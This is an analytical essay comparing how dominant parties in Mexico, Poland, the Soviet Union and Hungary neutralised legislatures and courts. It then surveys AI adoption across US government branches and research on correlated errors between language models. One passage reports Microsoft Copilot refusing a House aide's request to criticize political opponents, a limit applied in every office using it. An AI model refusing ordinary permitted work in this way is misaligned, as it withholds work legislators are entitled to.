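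In March 2018 China's National People's Congress voted to remove the president's two-term limit, allowing Xi Jinping to stay in office indefinitely. Deng Xiaoping's generation had adopted the limit in 1982, after Mao's long rule, to prevent one person from keeping power for life. In a secret ballot, 2,958 delegates voted for the change, two voted against it and three abstained.

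## Before-and-after cases: parties that gained or lost control

Comparing one country before and after a change in party control avoids some of the problems of comparing different countries. If the constitution stays much the same, and the legislature and courts start behaving differently soon after a party gains or loses control, the change in control is a likely cause. Changes of party control in Washington allow this comparison every few years. Countries where one party ruled for decades allow a harder test, because officials there had whole careers to get used to obeying the party and held some legal powers that nobody had ever used.

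Before-and-after comparisons can mislead for two reasons. Parties often lose power during a recession or after a foreign ally deserts them, and these events may change how judges and legislators behave whoever is in charge. A party with a large majority can also rewrite the constitution, so the text and the party in control change together. These problems affect the Mexican case least. Mexico's 1917 constitution is still in force, although Congress has amended it hundreds of times.

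### Mexico under the PRI

The 1917 constitution gave Mexico an elected president, a two-chamber Congress and a Supreme Court. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), founded under another name in 1929, held the presidency until 2000. *The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style* (Weingast, 2003) describes the party as holding a monopoly over every level of government for 70 years, so the separate state governments added little protection. The monopoly had loosened by 1989, when an opposition party won a governorship for the first time.

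In *Political Sources of Presidencialismo in Mexico*, a chapter first published in 1997, the political scientist Jeffrey Weldon wrote that Mexico's president seemed to have wider powers than any other president in Latin America. He traced this dominance to four conditions: the constitution set up a presidential system, one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, that party's legislators were disciplined, and the president was the party's recognized leader. If any condition failed, the president would have to rely on his constitutional powers, which were much more modest.

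Mexican politics from 1928 to 1934 is good evidence that leading the party mattered. Plutarco Elías Calles, a former president, founded the ruling party and remained its real leader while three other men held the presidency. One of them, Pascual Ortiz Rubio, resigned in 1932 after Calles turned against him. Lázaro Cárdenas, who became president in 1934, removed Calles's allies from the cabinet and expelled him from the country in 1936. From then on the president led the party, and the presidency became far stronger, although its constitutional powers had not grown much.

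The constitution did change in ways that helped the party. In 1933 an amendment barred legislators from serving consecutive terms, so a deputy needed a new job every three years and usually had to get it from the party. In 1934 another amendment replaced the life tenure of Supreme Court justices with six-year terms that matched the president's. Congress restored life tenure ten years later.

In September 1982, during a debt crisis, President José López Portillo nationalized Mexico's private banks by decree. Congress, where the PRI had a huge majority, amended the constitution to fit the decree within three months.

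### Congress and the Supreme Court after 1997

In July 1997 the PRI won only 239 of the 500 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. It kept the Senate and the presidency, and the rules for passing laws did not change. But Weldon's second condition no longer held, and lawmaking changed almost at once. According to counts by the political scientist Benito Nacif, the president's bills made up more than three quarters of the laws Congress passed in the previous three years, but only about a fifth in the next three. Most of the president's bills still passed, so the main change was that legislators wrote many more laws of their own.

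A later banking crisis is a useful comparison with 1982. In March 1998 President Ernesto Zedillo asked Congress to turn about 550 billion pesos of guarantees from a bank rescue into public debt. The deputies refused to approve his plan as it stood and hired an outside auditor to examine the rescue. That December they passed a different law, with votes from the PRI and the conservative National Action Party (PAN). The government withheld the records of one failed bank, which opposition deputies suspected of helping to finance PRI campaigns, so the chamber sued. In August 2000 the Supreme Court ordered Zedillo to hand over the records.

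By then the PRI had lost the presidency too. Vicente Fox of the PAN won the election of July 2000, but his party had no majority in either chamber. The constitution had long required presidents to ask permission to travel abroad. In April 2002 the Senate used this minor power to refuse for the first time, blocking a trip by Fox to the United States and Canada. Fox's plan to tax food and medicine also failed, and some scholars began to argue that Mexico needed new rules to make it easier to govern.

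The courts are a less clear case, because a PRI government strengthened the Supreme Court before the party lost its majority. In December 1994 Zedillo won an amendment that removed all the sitting justices, cut the Court from 26 members to 11 and made it easier to challenge laws. Julio Ríos-Figueroa studied the Court's constitutional rulings from 1994 to 2002 and found that it became more willing to rule against the PRI as control of the elected branches became more divided. The amendment gave the justices stronger legal powers, and divided government probably made it safer for them to use those powers.

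The peso collapsed in December 1994, and a 1996 reform ended the government's role in running elections. Both help explain why the PRI lost its majority, but they do not easily explain why Congress then started to refuse the president. The economic crisis of 1982 was at least as frightening, yet the PRI's deputies approved what the president had done.

### Morena and the elected judges

Later events in Mexico test the theory in the opposite direction. Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the presidency in 2018, and his new party, Morena, controlled both chambers of Congress with its allies. The coalition later lost the two-thirds majority in the lower house that it needed to amend the constitution without opposition votes, and the Supreme Court continued to rule against it. In April 2023, for example, the Court struck down a law placing the National Guard, a federal police force, under the army.

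In June 2024 Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency for Morena. Its coalition took about 73% of the seats in the lower house with roughly 54% of the vote, and fell just short of two thirds in the Senate. That September a PAN senator changed sides, giving the coalition the 86 votes it needed for an amendment to replace appointed judges with elected ones. The same month Congress wrote the army's control of the National Guard into the constitution, overriding the Court's ruling of the previous year.

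The old Supreme Court tried to limit the judicial reform in November 2024. A draft by Justice Juan Luis González Alcántara would have confined elections to Supreme Court justices and electoral magistrates and struck down a rule letting judges stay anonymous in organized crime cases. Seven of the 11 justices supported limiting the reform, but the Court's rules required eight. Chief Justice Norma Piña proposed a lower threshold, but González opposed her, saying the rules of the game could not be "established mid-play," according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico to move forward with judicial elections after Supreme Court stalemate*. Only the three justices considered close to the government chose to stand for election.

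Mexico held judicial elections on June 1, 2025, becoming the first country to elect judges at every level, according to Dawn's *Indigenous lawyer becomes Mexico's first elected CJ* (2025). About 13% of voters took part. Supporters of the reform said it would make a corrupt and remote judiciary answer to the public. But Americas Quarterly reports that Morena informally handed out "cheat sheets" naming its preferred candidates, and that every Supreme Court candidate on them won. Four of the nine new justices will serve until 2033, four until 2036 and one until 2039.

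The new Supreme Court has mostly helped the government in the cases that have drawn attention. An investigation by the newspaper El Universal found at least six rulings in favor of reforms and decrees, according to Mexico News Daily's *In Bloomberg report, business sector bashes Mexico's new judiciary*. One ruling lets the government's financial intelligence unit freeze bank accounts on suspicion of money laundering, without a court order. Valdés and González (2026) point out in *A preliminary assessment of the new Mexican Supreme Court's performance so far* that this reversed the Court's 2018 precedent.

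Chief Justice Hugo Aguilar rejected the criticism in September 2026, saying at a ceremony Sheinbaum attended that "the Federal Judiciary is autonomous" (Mexico News Daily, *A year in, Mexico's newly constituted Supreme Court stresses autonomy*). Six rulings in the government's favor don't prove him wrong, since a court may uphold a law because it is valid. The reversed precedent is better evidence against him, because the government won on a question it had lost before the judges changed. Still, the new justices were chosen by a new method and took office under a stronger party. It is hard to separate the effects of the two, since an appointed court filled by Morena might have ruled the same way.

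Morena's case also shows a limit of the research design. The coalition gained its large majority in June 2024 and changed the constitution in September. A party strong enough to capture a court may also be strong enough to rewrite the rules about courts, so the constitutional text is least likely to stay constant where the party's effect is largest.

### Poland and the Soviet Union, 1989 to 1991

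Poland's communists lost their majority in parliament because two small parties changed sides. The United Peasant Party and the Democratic Party had accepted communist leadership since the 1940s and had seats in parliament mainly because the communists gave them some. In April 1989, after months of strikes and negotiations, the government agreed with the Solidarity trade union to hold partly free elections, with 65% of the seats in the lower house reserved for the communists and their allies. In June Solidarity won every lower-house seat it could contest and all but one of the 100 seats in a new Senate.

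| Group in the lower house | Seats |
|---|---|
| Communists | 173 |
| United Peasant Party | 76 |
| Democratic Party | 27 |
| Catholic groups allied with the communists | 23 |
| Solidarity | 161 |

The communists and their allies together had 299 of the 460 seats, but their majority depended on two small parties, the peasants and the Democrats, which together with Solidarity had 264. In August the two parties agreed to a coalition with Solidarity. Less than twelve weeks after the election, parliament elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic journalist, as prime minister by 378 votes to 4. The constitution still described the communist party as the leading political force until parliament removed that clause in December.

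The small parties probably broke with the communists because their members expected to face free elections soon and did not want to share the communists' defeat. They had always had the legal right to vote against the government, but in 1989 they had a strong new reason to use it and were much less afraid to do so.

Foreign power mattered more in Poland than in Mexico, because Soviet troops might have reversed the change in 1989 if Mikhail Gorbachev had not let it stand. Soviet-led forces had ended a parliamentary revival in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Adéla Gjuričová, in the volume edited by Sablin and Moniz Bandeira, describes how the National Assembly there began to assert itself within months under a reforming communist leadership, though 225 of its 300 members had been communists earlier in the decade. It pressed President Antonín Novotný to resign after a scandal over a defecting general,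 and it amended the press law to forbid censorship. When the troops invaded that August, deputies barricaded themselves inside the building for days. But the assembly became obedient again within weeks, and in October only four members voted against the treaty that let Soviet troops stay.

Gorbachev had already changed the Soviet parliament. A constitutional amendment of December 1988 created a Congress of People's Deputies, which chose a smaller, full-time Supreme Soviet from its members. In the March 1989 election, many seats had more than one candidate. Voters could also defeat an unopposed candidate by crossing out his name, as they did with Leningrad's regional party chief.

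About 88% of the new deputies belonged to the Communist Party, up from about 71% in the previous Supreme Soviet, but they were much less obedient. In the summer of 1989 the Supreme Soviet refused to confirm several of the prime minister's nominees, including his choice for culture minister. This suggests that party control had depended more on choosing the candidates and enforcing discipline than on party membership. The assemblies also became places of real political contest before the party lost its constitutional monopoly, which the Congress removed in March 1990. That September a new committee on constitutional supervision ruled against a decree by Gorbachev on demonstrations in central Moscow.

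Gorbachev had encouraged some of this, and the economy was failing, so it is hard to say how much the assemblies would have done under a leader who resisted them. By 1991 they had gone well beyond what he wanted. Russia's parliament had made Boris Yeltsin its chairman against Gorbachev's wishes and declared Russian law superior to Soviet law. Yeltsin, by then Russia's elected president, banned the Communist Party in November 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved the next month.

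The party's disappearance left nobody to settle disputes between the organs it had directed. Russia's organs became independent very quickly, under rules that were not designed for independent organs. The Soviet-era constitution let Congress decide almost any question, a power that had meant little while the party decided everything. Now Congress and Yeltsin both claimed the final word on economic reform. In September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved parliament, and the Constitutional Court found that he had broken the constitution. In October the army shelled the parliament building. In December voters approved a new constitution with a much stronger president.

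### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in 2010 and more than two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. The 2008 financial crisis and anger at the previous government both helped it win, according to BTI's *Hungary* (2026). Fidesz wrote a new constitution, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and restricted the court's power to review budget and tax laws.

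Hungary shows how lawful appointments can disable checks, though it is a poor case for studying what happens when the legal text stays constant. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, explains that Fidesz gave its appointees terms of six, nine and twelve years, while parliamentary elections are held every four. Péter Polt, a founding member of the party, was prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025, and Scheppele writes that he never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. In 2025 parliament made him president of the Constitutional Court, with a term running to 2037.

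Fidesz had also created a check that seemed more likely to constrain its opponents than itself. The budget needed the consent of a three-member council, whose members' terms ran to 2029, 2031 and 2034. If two members refused and parliament missed its March budget deadline, the president could dissolve parliament and call new elections. These officials, who had never resisted Fidesz, could therefore have brought down the government that replaced it.

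On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, helped by the same electoral system that had favored Fidesz. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) reports that 54% of the vote gave Tisza 70% of the seats, while the same share had given Fidesz 67.8% in 2022. Scheppele, writing before that summer's changes, expected President Tamás Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to block the most important reforms.

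Hungary's parliament amended the constitution on July 13 by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. The amendment ended President Sulyok's term, and he signed it. *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that he said he respected the letter of the law and had no choice. Fidesz itself had barred the Constitutional Court in 2013 from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments, so Sulyok's allies on the Court had few grounds to block this one.

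The same amendment abolished the budget council's veto and restored the Court's full power to review financial laws. It also brought back an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the 15, including Polt (OSW, *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, 2026). Fidesz had similarly forced out many ordinary judges in 2012 by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62, a change that the European Union's highest court found unlawful.

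Poland's more recent history suggests that Tisza's large majority was decisive. The Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015 to 2023 and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with supporters. Donald Tusk's coalition then won an ordinary majority, too small to amend the constitution or override a hostile president's vetoes. Scheppele finds that it had made only modest gains after nearly three years. Long terms can protect a party's appointees from an ordinary majority for years, while a supermajority can remove them in a few months.

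The speed of Hungary's changes troubled both opponents and supporters of Orbán. In *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (Sándor Palace, 2026), Sulyok's office argued to Europe's main advisory body on constitutional law that the reasons for removing him were political, not legal. Human Rights Watch said the maneuver recalled the Fidesz era, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, accepted the age limit for judges but objected to applying it immediately to those already in office. From the right, McCarthy (2026) complained in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* that Magyar was weakening barriers that had protected Hungary from the European Union.

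Foreign money influenced Magyar's government. The European Union had frozen funds over corruption and judicial independence, and in May it agreed to release 16.4 billion euros if Hungary made reforms. Magyar had already campaigned on restoring checks on power, so the money probably affected the timing and details of the reforms more than their direction.

Prosecutors changed their behavior quickly. The prosecutor general resigned in July under pressure from Magyar. By early November three former ministers were in detention, including Orbán's former central bank governor, according to Boursorama's *La Hongrie élit un nouveau procureur général après la chute d'Orban* (2026). Two of them had been in custody since September, while the top post was vacant. The new prosecutor general, Péter Fejes, apologized to parliament for the office's past inaction. But the winning party wants the losing party's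 ministers prosecuted, so a serious investigation of someone in Tisza would be a stronger sign of independence.

Tisza had nominated the new president, András Baka, but parliament twice rejected his first candidate for prosecutor general, according to HírTV's *Kétszer elutasították az államfő jelöltjét, most megválasztották az új legfőbb ügyészt* (2026). Boursorama attributes the rejection to suspicions about the candidate's brother. The votes may have been a real check on the president, or Tisza's deputies may have been following Magyar's lead.

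On November 2, the constitutional judges again chose their own president, electing Pál Sonnevend, a law professor who had criticized Fidesz's constitutional changes in his academic work, according to 444's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság elnöke, a testület iránti bizalom helyreállítását ígéri* (2026). Parliament had elected six new judges since July, as Székelyhon's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság elnökét Magyarországon* (2026) shows. The Court has its old powers back but has not yet had to use them in a major conflict with the party that restored them.

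### Quick revivals and lasting losses

Legislatures revived faster than other institutions in these countries. Mexico's deputies, Poland's small parties and the Soviet assemblies all began to resist within months of a change in party control or in how deputies won their seats. They did much of this with powers that ruling parties had left in their constitutions, probably because those powers were no threat while nobody dared to use them.

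Courts usually needed more time or new judges. Mexico's Supreme Court became bolder over several years, and the 1994 amendment helped make this possible. Hungary's Constitutional Court changed only after the new majority changed its membership. A legislator can respond to an election at once, but a judge the old party chose may share its views for the rest of a long career.

Some losses last because they are written into appointments and rules. Without Tisza's supermajority, Fidesz's judges would have remained in office for years, and Mexico's new justices will serve until at least 2033 unless somebody changes the constitution again. Removing such officials quickly also has a drawback, since each new majority learns that it can do the same. Scheppele cites research finding that 90% of democracies that recovered from autocratic rule in the last thirty years suffered another autocratic episode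 within five years. The figure covers countries with very different histories, so it is more useful as a warning about Hungary than as a forecast.

Party control can also survive in one part of a country after it ends elsewhere. The PRI has never lost the governorship of Coahuila, a state in northern Mexico. Between 2005 and 2011, the state's debt grew from a few hundred million pesos to about 36 billion, partly through loans that officials obtained with forged documents. Coahuila's legislature did not stop the increase, although the national Congress had begun to resist presidents more than a decade earlier.

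Mexico's Congress also suffered a lasting loss of expertise. When the deputies wanted to examine the bank rescue in 1998, they had to hire a foreign auditor because their own audit office was weak. Congress did not set up a stronger one until the end of 2000. The chamber had always had the legal right to inspect the government's accounts, but during decades without an opposition majority it had little reason to build an office that could do so.

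## AI systems already in use across branches of government

Staff in all three branches of the US government now use AI, and some of them use the same products. People familiar with the House of Representatives said it adopted chatbots quickly because the executive branch was spreading AI through its agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One of them said Congress could not oversee the executive branch effectively without keeping pace. Mexico's deputies faced a similar problem in 1998, when they had to hire outside experts to examine the bank rescue. A legislature in that position today can also turn to AI.

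### What two offices can share

Two public bodies can share an AI system to different degrees. They may use different models from the same supplier, or the same model with different instructions and documents. If the instructions and documents also match, the model will probably give both bodies much the same answer. The effect on their independence then depends on how far both rely on that answer without checking it.

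Suppose a Senate aide and a judge's clerk both use ChatGPT. They share a supplier and perhaps a model. If the aide asks for a summary of a farm bill and the clerk asks about a bankruptcy rule, neither can repeat the other's mistake. But if both paste in the same agency report and adopt the model's summary, the Senate and the court rely on the same reading of that report.

A purchase order can show only that two bodies share a supplier or, if it names the version, a model. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models, so an office with Copilot and an office with ChatGPT may be using closely related models even though their purchase orders name different products. POPVOX, which publishes data on Congress, found about $157,000 of identifiable spending on AI tools in House records from January 2025 through March 2026, about 72% of it on OpenAI's products. No entry named Copilot,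 although the House had bought 6,000 licenses for it.

Claims about how many people use these systems also need care. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) states that 10,000 scientists and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory use its model, Claude, every day. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports only that Claude is available across the laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. Both can be true only if almost all of them used Claude daily.

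Reliance is the hardest of the four to measure. Suppose a committee's staff adopts an AI system's answer on 40% of legal questions, and a court's chambers on 20%. If these habits are unrelated, both bodies rely on AI for the same question 8% of the time. If both use it for the same kind of question, such as the meaning of a long technical statute, the overlap could reach 20%.

### One offer to three branches

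The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchasing contracts for the federal government. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its main purchasing schedule. On August 12 it announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to agencies in all three branches for one dollar each, for up to a year. OpenAI's similar deal covered only the executive branch, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*.

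According to GSA (2025), Congress and the courts had to approve Claude for themselves and buy it through their own contracts, so the offer of Claude to both branches does not prove that either used it. Some executive agencies did use Claude. Axios reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, listed it as a pilot project, and that a NASA laboratory used it to help plan a rover's drive on Mars.

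A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department ended the company's offer to all three branches. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses," but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA then terminated the one-dollar agreement, which also ended the offer to Congress and the courts, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).

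The House approves its own tools and still listed Claude among them that June, so the president's order did not decide what legislators could use. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, also limited the order's effect within the executive branch by pausing its implementation on March 26, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to its schedule and its own chat service (GSA 2026). Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August.

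In a separate case in Washington, a federal appeals court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the Defense Department stopped using the company's products. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after deployment. Most AI suppliers could update their models in this way, so the court's reasoning would cover many of them. Such an update could reach customers in several branches at once.

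The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the ruling could let the government act against contractors it dislikes. A president with that power could decide which models executive agencies use, but would have less influence over Congress and the courts as long as they keep approving and buying their own tools.

### Chatbots in Congress

The House banned staff from using Microsoft Copilot in 2024, the same year the Committee on House Administration approved the chamber's first AI policy. About eighteen months after the ban, in September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that Copilot was coming to the House (Axios, *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, 2025). By mid-December, 150 members' offices had licenses, according to the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), and in January the House offered them to every office.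 By August 2026 staff were using roughly half of the 6,000 licenses.

In March 2026 the Senate's chief information officer approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for work with Senate data. Every Senate employee could have Copilot, plus a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The approval memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, suggests using Copilot for drafting, summaries, briefing material and research. It says Copilot Chat does not search Senate files on its own and works only from what a user gives it. Two Senate offices with the same product may therefore give it quite different documents.

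The House and Senate lists of approved AI tools overlap heavily. In Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?*, Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, says the House allows Claude but the Senate does not. Each member decides how much their office may use the approved tools, so some offices have adopted them fully and others ban them.

Some of this work is oversight of the executive branch. An aide to a House or Senate subcommittee told reporters that the subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. If an agency's staff used the same model to predict those questions, their predictions might be fairly accurate. The subcommittee could also miss a line of questioning that the model did not propose, though this would be less likely if its aides knew the agency.

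House rules bar staff from giving constituents' personal information to chatbots, using chatbots to make personnel decisions, or letting them finalize legislation. But most staff who spoke to reporters did not know the rules, and none could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Wilson (2026) told a House committee in March that staff in every training session she had given felt behind and unsure what was allowed. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, set stricter rules for her office. Her staff may not use AI to produce final speeches, and the office makes unannounced checks.

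When a House aide asked Copilot to criticize political opponents, it replied that it could not criticize parties, politicians or political groups. This restriction probably protects the House from complaints about partisan use of public money. But criticizing politicians is a large part of a legislature's job, and a single product setting limits it in every office that depends on Copilot. For now, House staff can switch to another chatbot.

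### Judges and their staff

Individual federal judges still make many of their own choices about AI, and the courts have no short list like the Senate's that applies to every judge. An AI task force of judges, court executives and staff distributed interim guidance in July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*. The guidance allows courts to use AI and covers its purchase and security, FedScoop reported.

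The best figures on federal judges' use of AI come from a random-sample survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers sent questions to 502 of the country's 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, followed by document review. 30% of the judges said they used AI for legal research themselves, and 40% said others in their chambers did.

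The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The 62% represents 69 judges. If none of the 390 who did not reply had ever used AI at work, the true share among all the judges surveyed would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey is a poor guide to AI use in the courts that review other judges' mistakes.

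Judges reported using legal research products with built-in AI, such as Westlaw's, more than general chatbots, so the AI systems they use overlap less with those used in Congress than a list of government contracts might suggest. The overlap may still be larger than judges realize, because a legal product can run on a general model. CoCounsel, one of the products in the survey, used OpenAI's GPT-4 when it launched in 2023.

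About a third of the judges permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24% had no official policy. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* described judges trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge had used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

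| Body | Products | Date | Permitted use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on GSA's schedule | Added August 2025; Claude removed February 2026 and later restored | Varies by agency; the Defense Department has stopped using Claude | GSA; GSA; MeriTalk |
| House | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Approved as of June 2026 | Drafting and research, but not final legislation, personnel decisions or work with constituents' personal data | Tews; The Philadelphia Inquirer |
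| Senate | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini | March 2026 | Drafting, summaries, briefing material and research | 404 Media |
| Federal courts | No single product; mostly legal research tools | Guidance July 2025; survey December 2025 | AI allowed in general, with rules that differ between chambers | FedScoop; Jaitley and colleagues |

OpenAI and Google are on the lists for the executive branch and both chambers of Congress, while Anthropic is on those for the executive branch and the House. The evidence that the branches use the same models is weaker, because the companies' products offer several models and change them often. There is little evidence that the branches give AI the same documents or rely on it in the same way. The judges' survey suggests that heavy reliance on AI was still unusual in the courts in late 2025.

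### One product for a whole judiciary

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders worry about a single branch sharing an AI system. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, December 2025), they accept that independent judges may choose AI models as tools, but object to judges throughout the judiciary using one dominant product run by a large technology company.

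Their worry makes sense because courts are also meant to check one another. An appeals court protects a defendant much less if its judges and the trial judge got the same mistaken reading of a statute from the same AI product. American judges already relied on a few legal databases before AI arrived, but a traditional database gives a judge cases to read, while an AI system can also tell her what they mean.

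Efforts to make AI safe for courts may help one product become dominant. In October 2025, New York's state court system issued rules limiting all its judges and employees to AI products it has approved, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025). This protects confidential records, but a short approved list also makes it more likely that two judges will consult the same model.

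Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta has used AI more openly. For a 2024 opinion on whether a robber had "physically restrained" a victim, he put the question to models from three companies, ten times each, and published the results. Lawyers could then criticize what he had done. Schneier and Sanders point out that a judge may have no duty to disclose such use.

Schneier and Sanders also warn that legislative offices give up power to party leaders or powerful interest groups if they use AI mainly to turn those groups' wishes into bills. In that case the party would control the legislators, and AI would only make its instructions easier to carry out. Schneier and Sanders think AI could equally help legislators develop their own positions without depending on lobbyists.

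### Brazil, France and Colombia

Schneier and Sanders cite a 2023 city ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, as the first law written entirely by AI. It barred the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. A councilman, Ramiro Rosário, had ChatGPT write the bill and told his colleagues only after it had become law. The council approved it unanimously and the mayor signed it, neither knowing that AI had written it. The ordinance seems to have been harmless, so the case does not show that they would have missed a harmful one.

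France's tax administration adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to help the government handle parliamentary amendments, which can number in the thousands for a single budget. The adapted model writes short, neutral summaries for the officials who prepare the government's response. Because it is based on Llama, even this national system can inherit some of a foreign supplier's errors. If members of parliament also used the summaries, they would learn about one another's proposals from a tool the executive designed.

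In 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case the next year, found that he had not let the chatbot replace his own reasoning, and called for guidelines for the country's judges on using AI. The court could examine his use of ChatGPT because he had included his questions and its answers in the ruling.

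### Who caught the mistakes

In 2025 two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders full of errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who had no part in the case. Wingate's order was a check on a state government, since it had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programs in public schools.

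Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors, and Senator Grassley then questioned the judges, according to PYMNTS. The legislature helped expose a failure in the courts, since Wingate had at first blamed "clerical errors" and gave a fuller account only after Grassley wrote to him. Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity, and an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT.

In Congress, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted part of a reply from Claude, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to a defense bill. People shared the mistake online. It was embarrassing but did not change the amendment itself.

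In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order drafted by a lawyer that relied on court decisions that did not exist. The state's court of appeals caught the error and threw the order out in June 2025. It suspected that AI had invented the decisions.

Anyone who looked up the Georgia citations could have found that the cases were fake. A plausible but wrong reading of a real statute would be much harder to notice, and a second body might even find it convincing if its own AI system gave the same reading.

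Contracts, lists of approved tools and surveys cannot show whether one branch has ever failed to check another because both used the same AI model. An investigator would need to know what each body's staff asked the model, which version they used and what they did with the reply. The investigator would also have to judge whether the second body would have caught the problem without AI. Chat logs could provide some of this information, but a congressional office or a judge's chambers would rarely have a reason to release them.

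## Experiments on shared models and correlated judgments

Experiments can answer some questions that contracts and surveys do not, because researchers know the right answers to their tests and can choose who gets help from an AI model. A shared AI system most threatens the checks between branches if models from different companies make the same mistakes, if officials accept those mistakes, and if telling a model to argue the other side does not expose them. The evidence is strongest on the first of these conditions.

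### Mistakes that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions anyway. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Models choosing among those options at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. In another dataset, 349 other models answered 12,032 questions that mostly had nine wrong options, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

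Models from different companies were only slightly more independent. In the larger group, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for features such as accuracy. In the smaller group, the difference was about 2 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. A legislature that switched to a rival company's best model would probably still make many of the same errors as a court that kept the old one.

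Some of this agreement may not reflect a defect in the models. Some wrong options tempt people as well as models, so random choice is a low baseline. Some official answers are also wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the source of these questions, contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer appear to share a mistake. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes.

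Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter comparison for 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten tests. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The average pair still shared more wrong answers than these estimates predicted.

Tieman and Markou also measured how similar the models' writing was, by checking how much better two models' text compressed together than apart. The least similar pairs by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their text did not predict excess agreement. A government that wants two independent models may therefore learn more from testing them than from checking which companies made them.

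Models also share errors on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If errors were independent, 15 models each right only 70% of the time would reach a correct majority about 95% of the time.

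However, a check can work without a majority if one body notices the problem. On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that all 37 models failed on only 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Using several models can therefore produce useful dissent, but officials would also hear many mistaken objections and would not know which model to believe.

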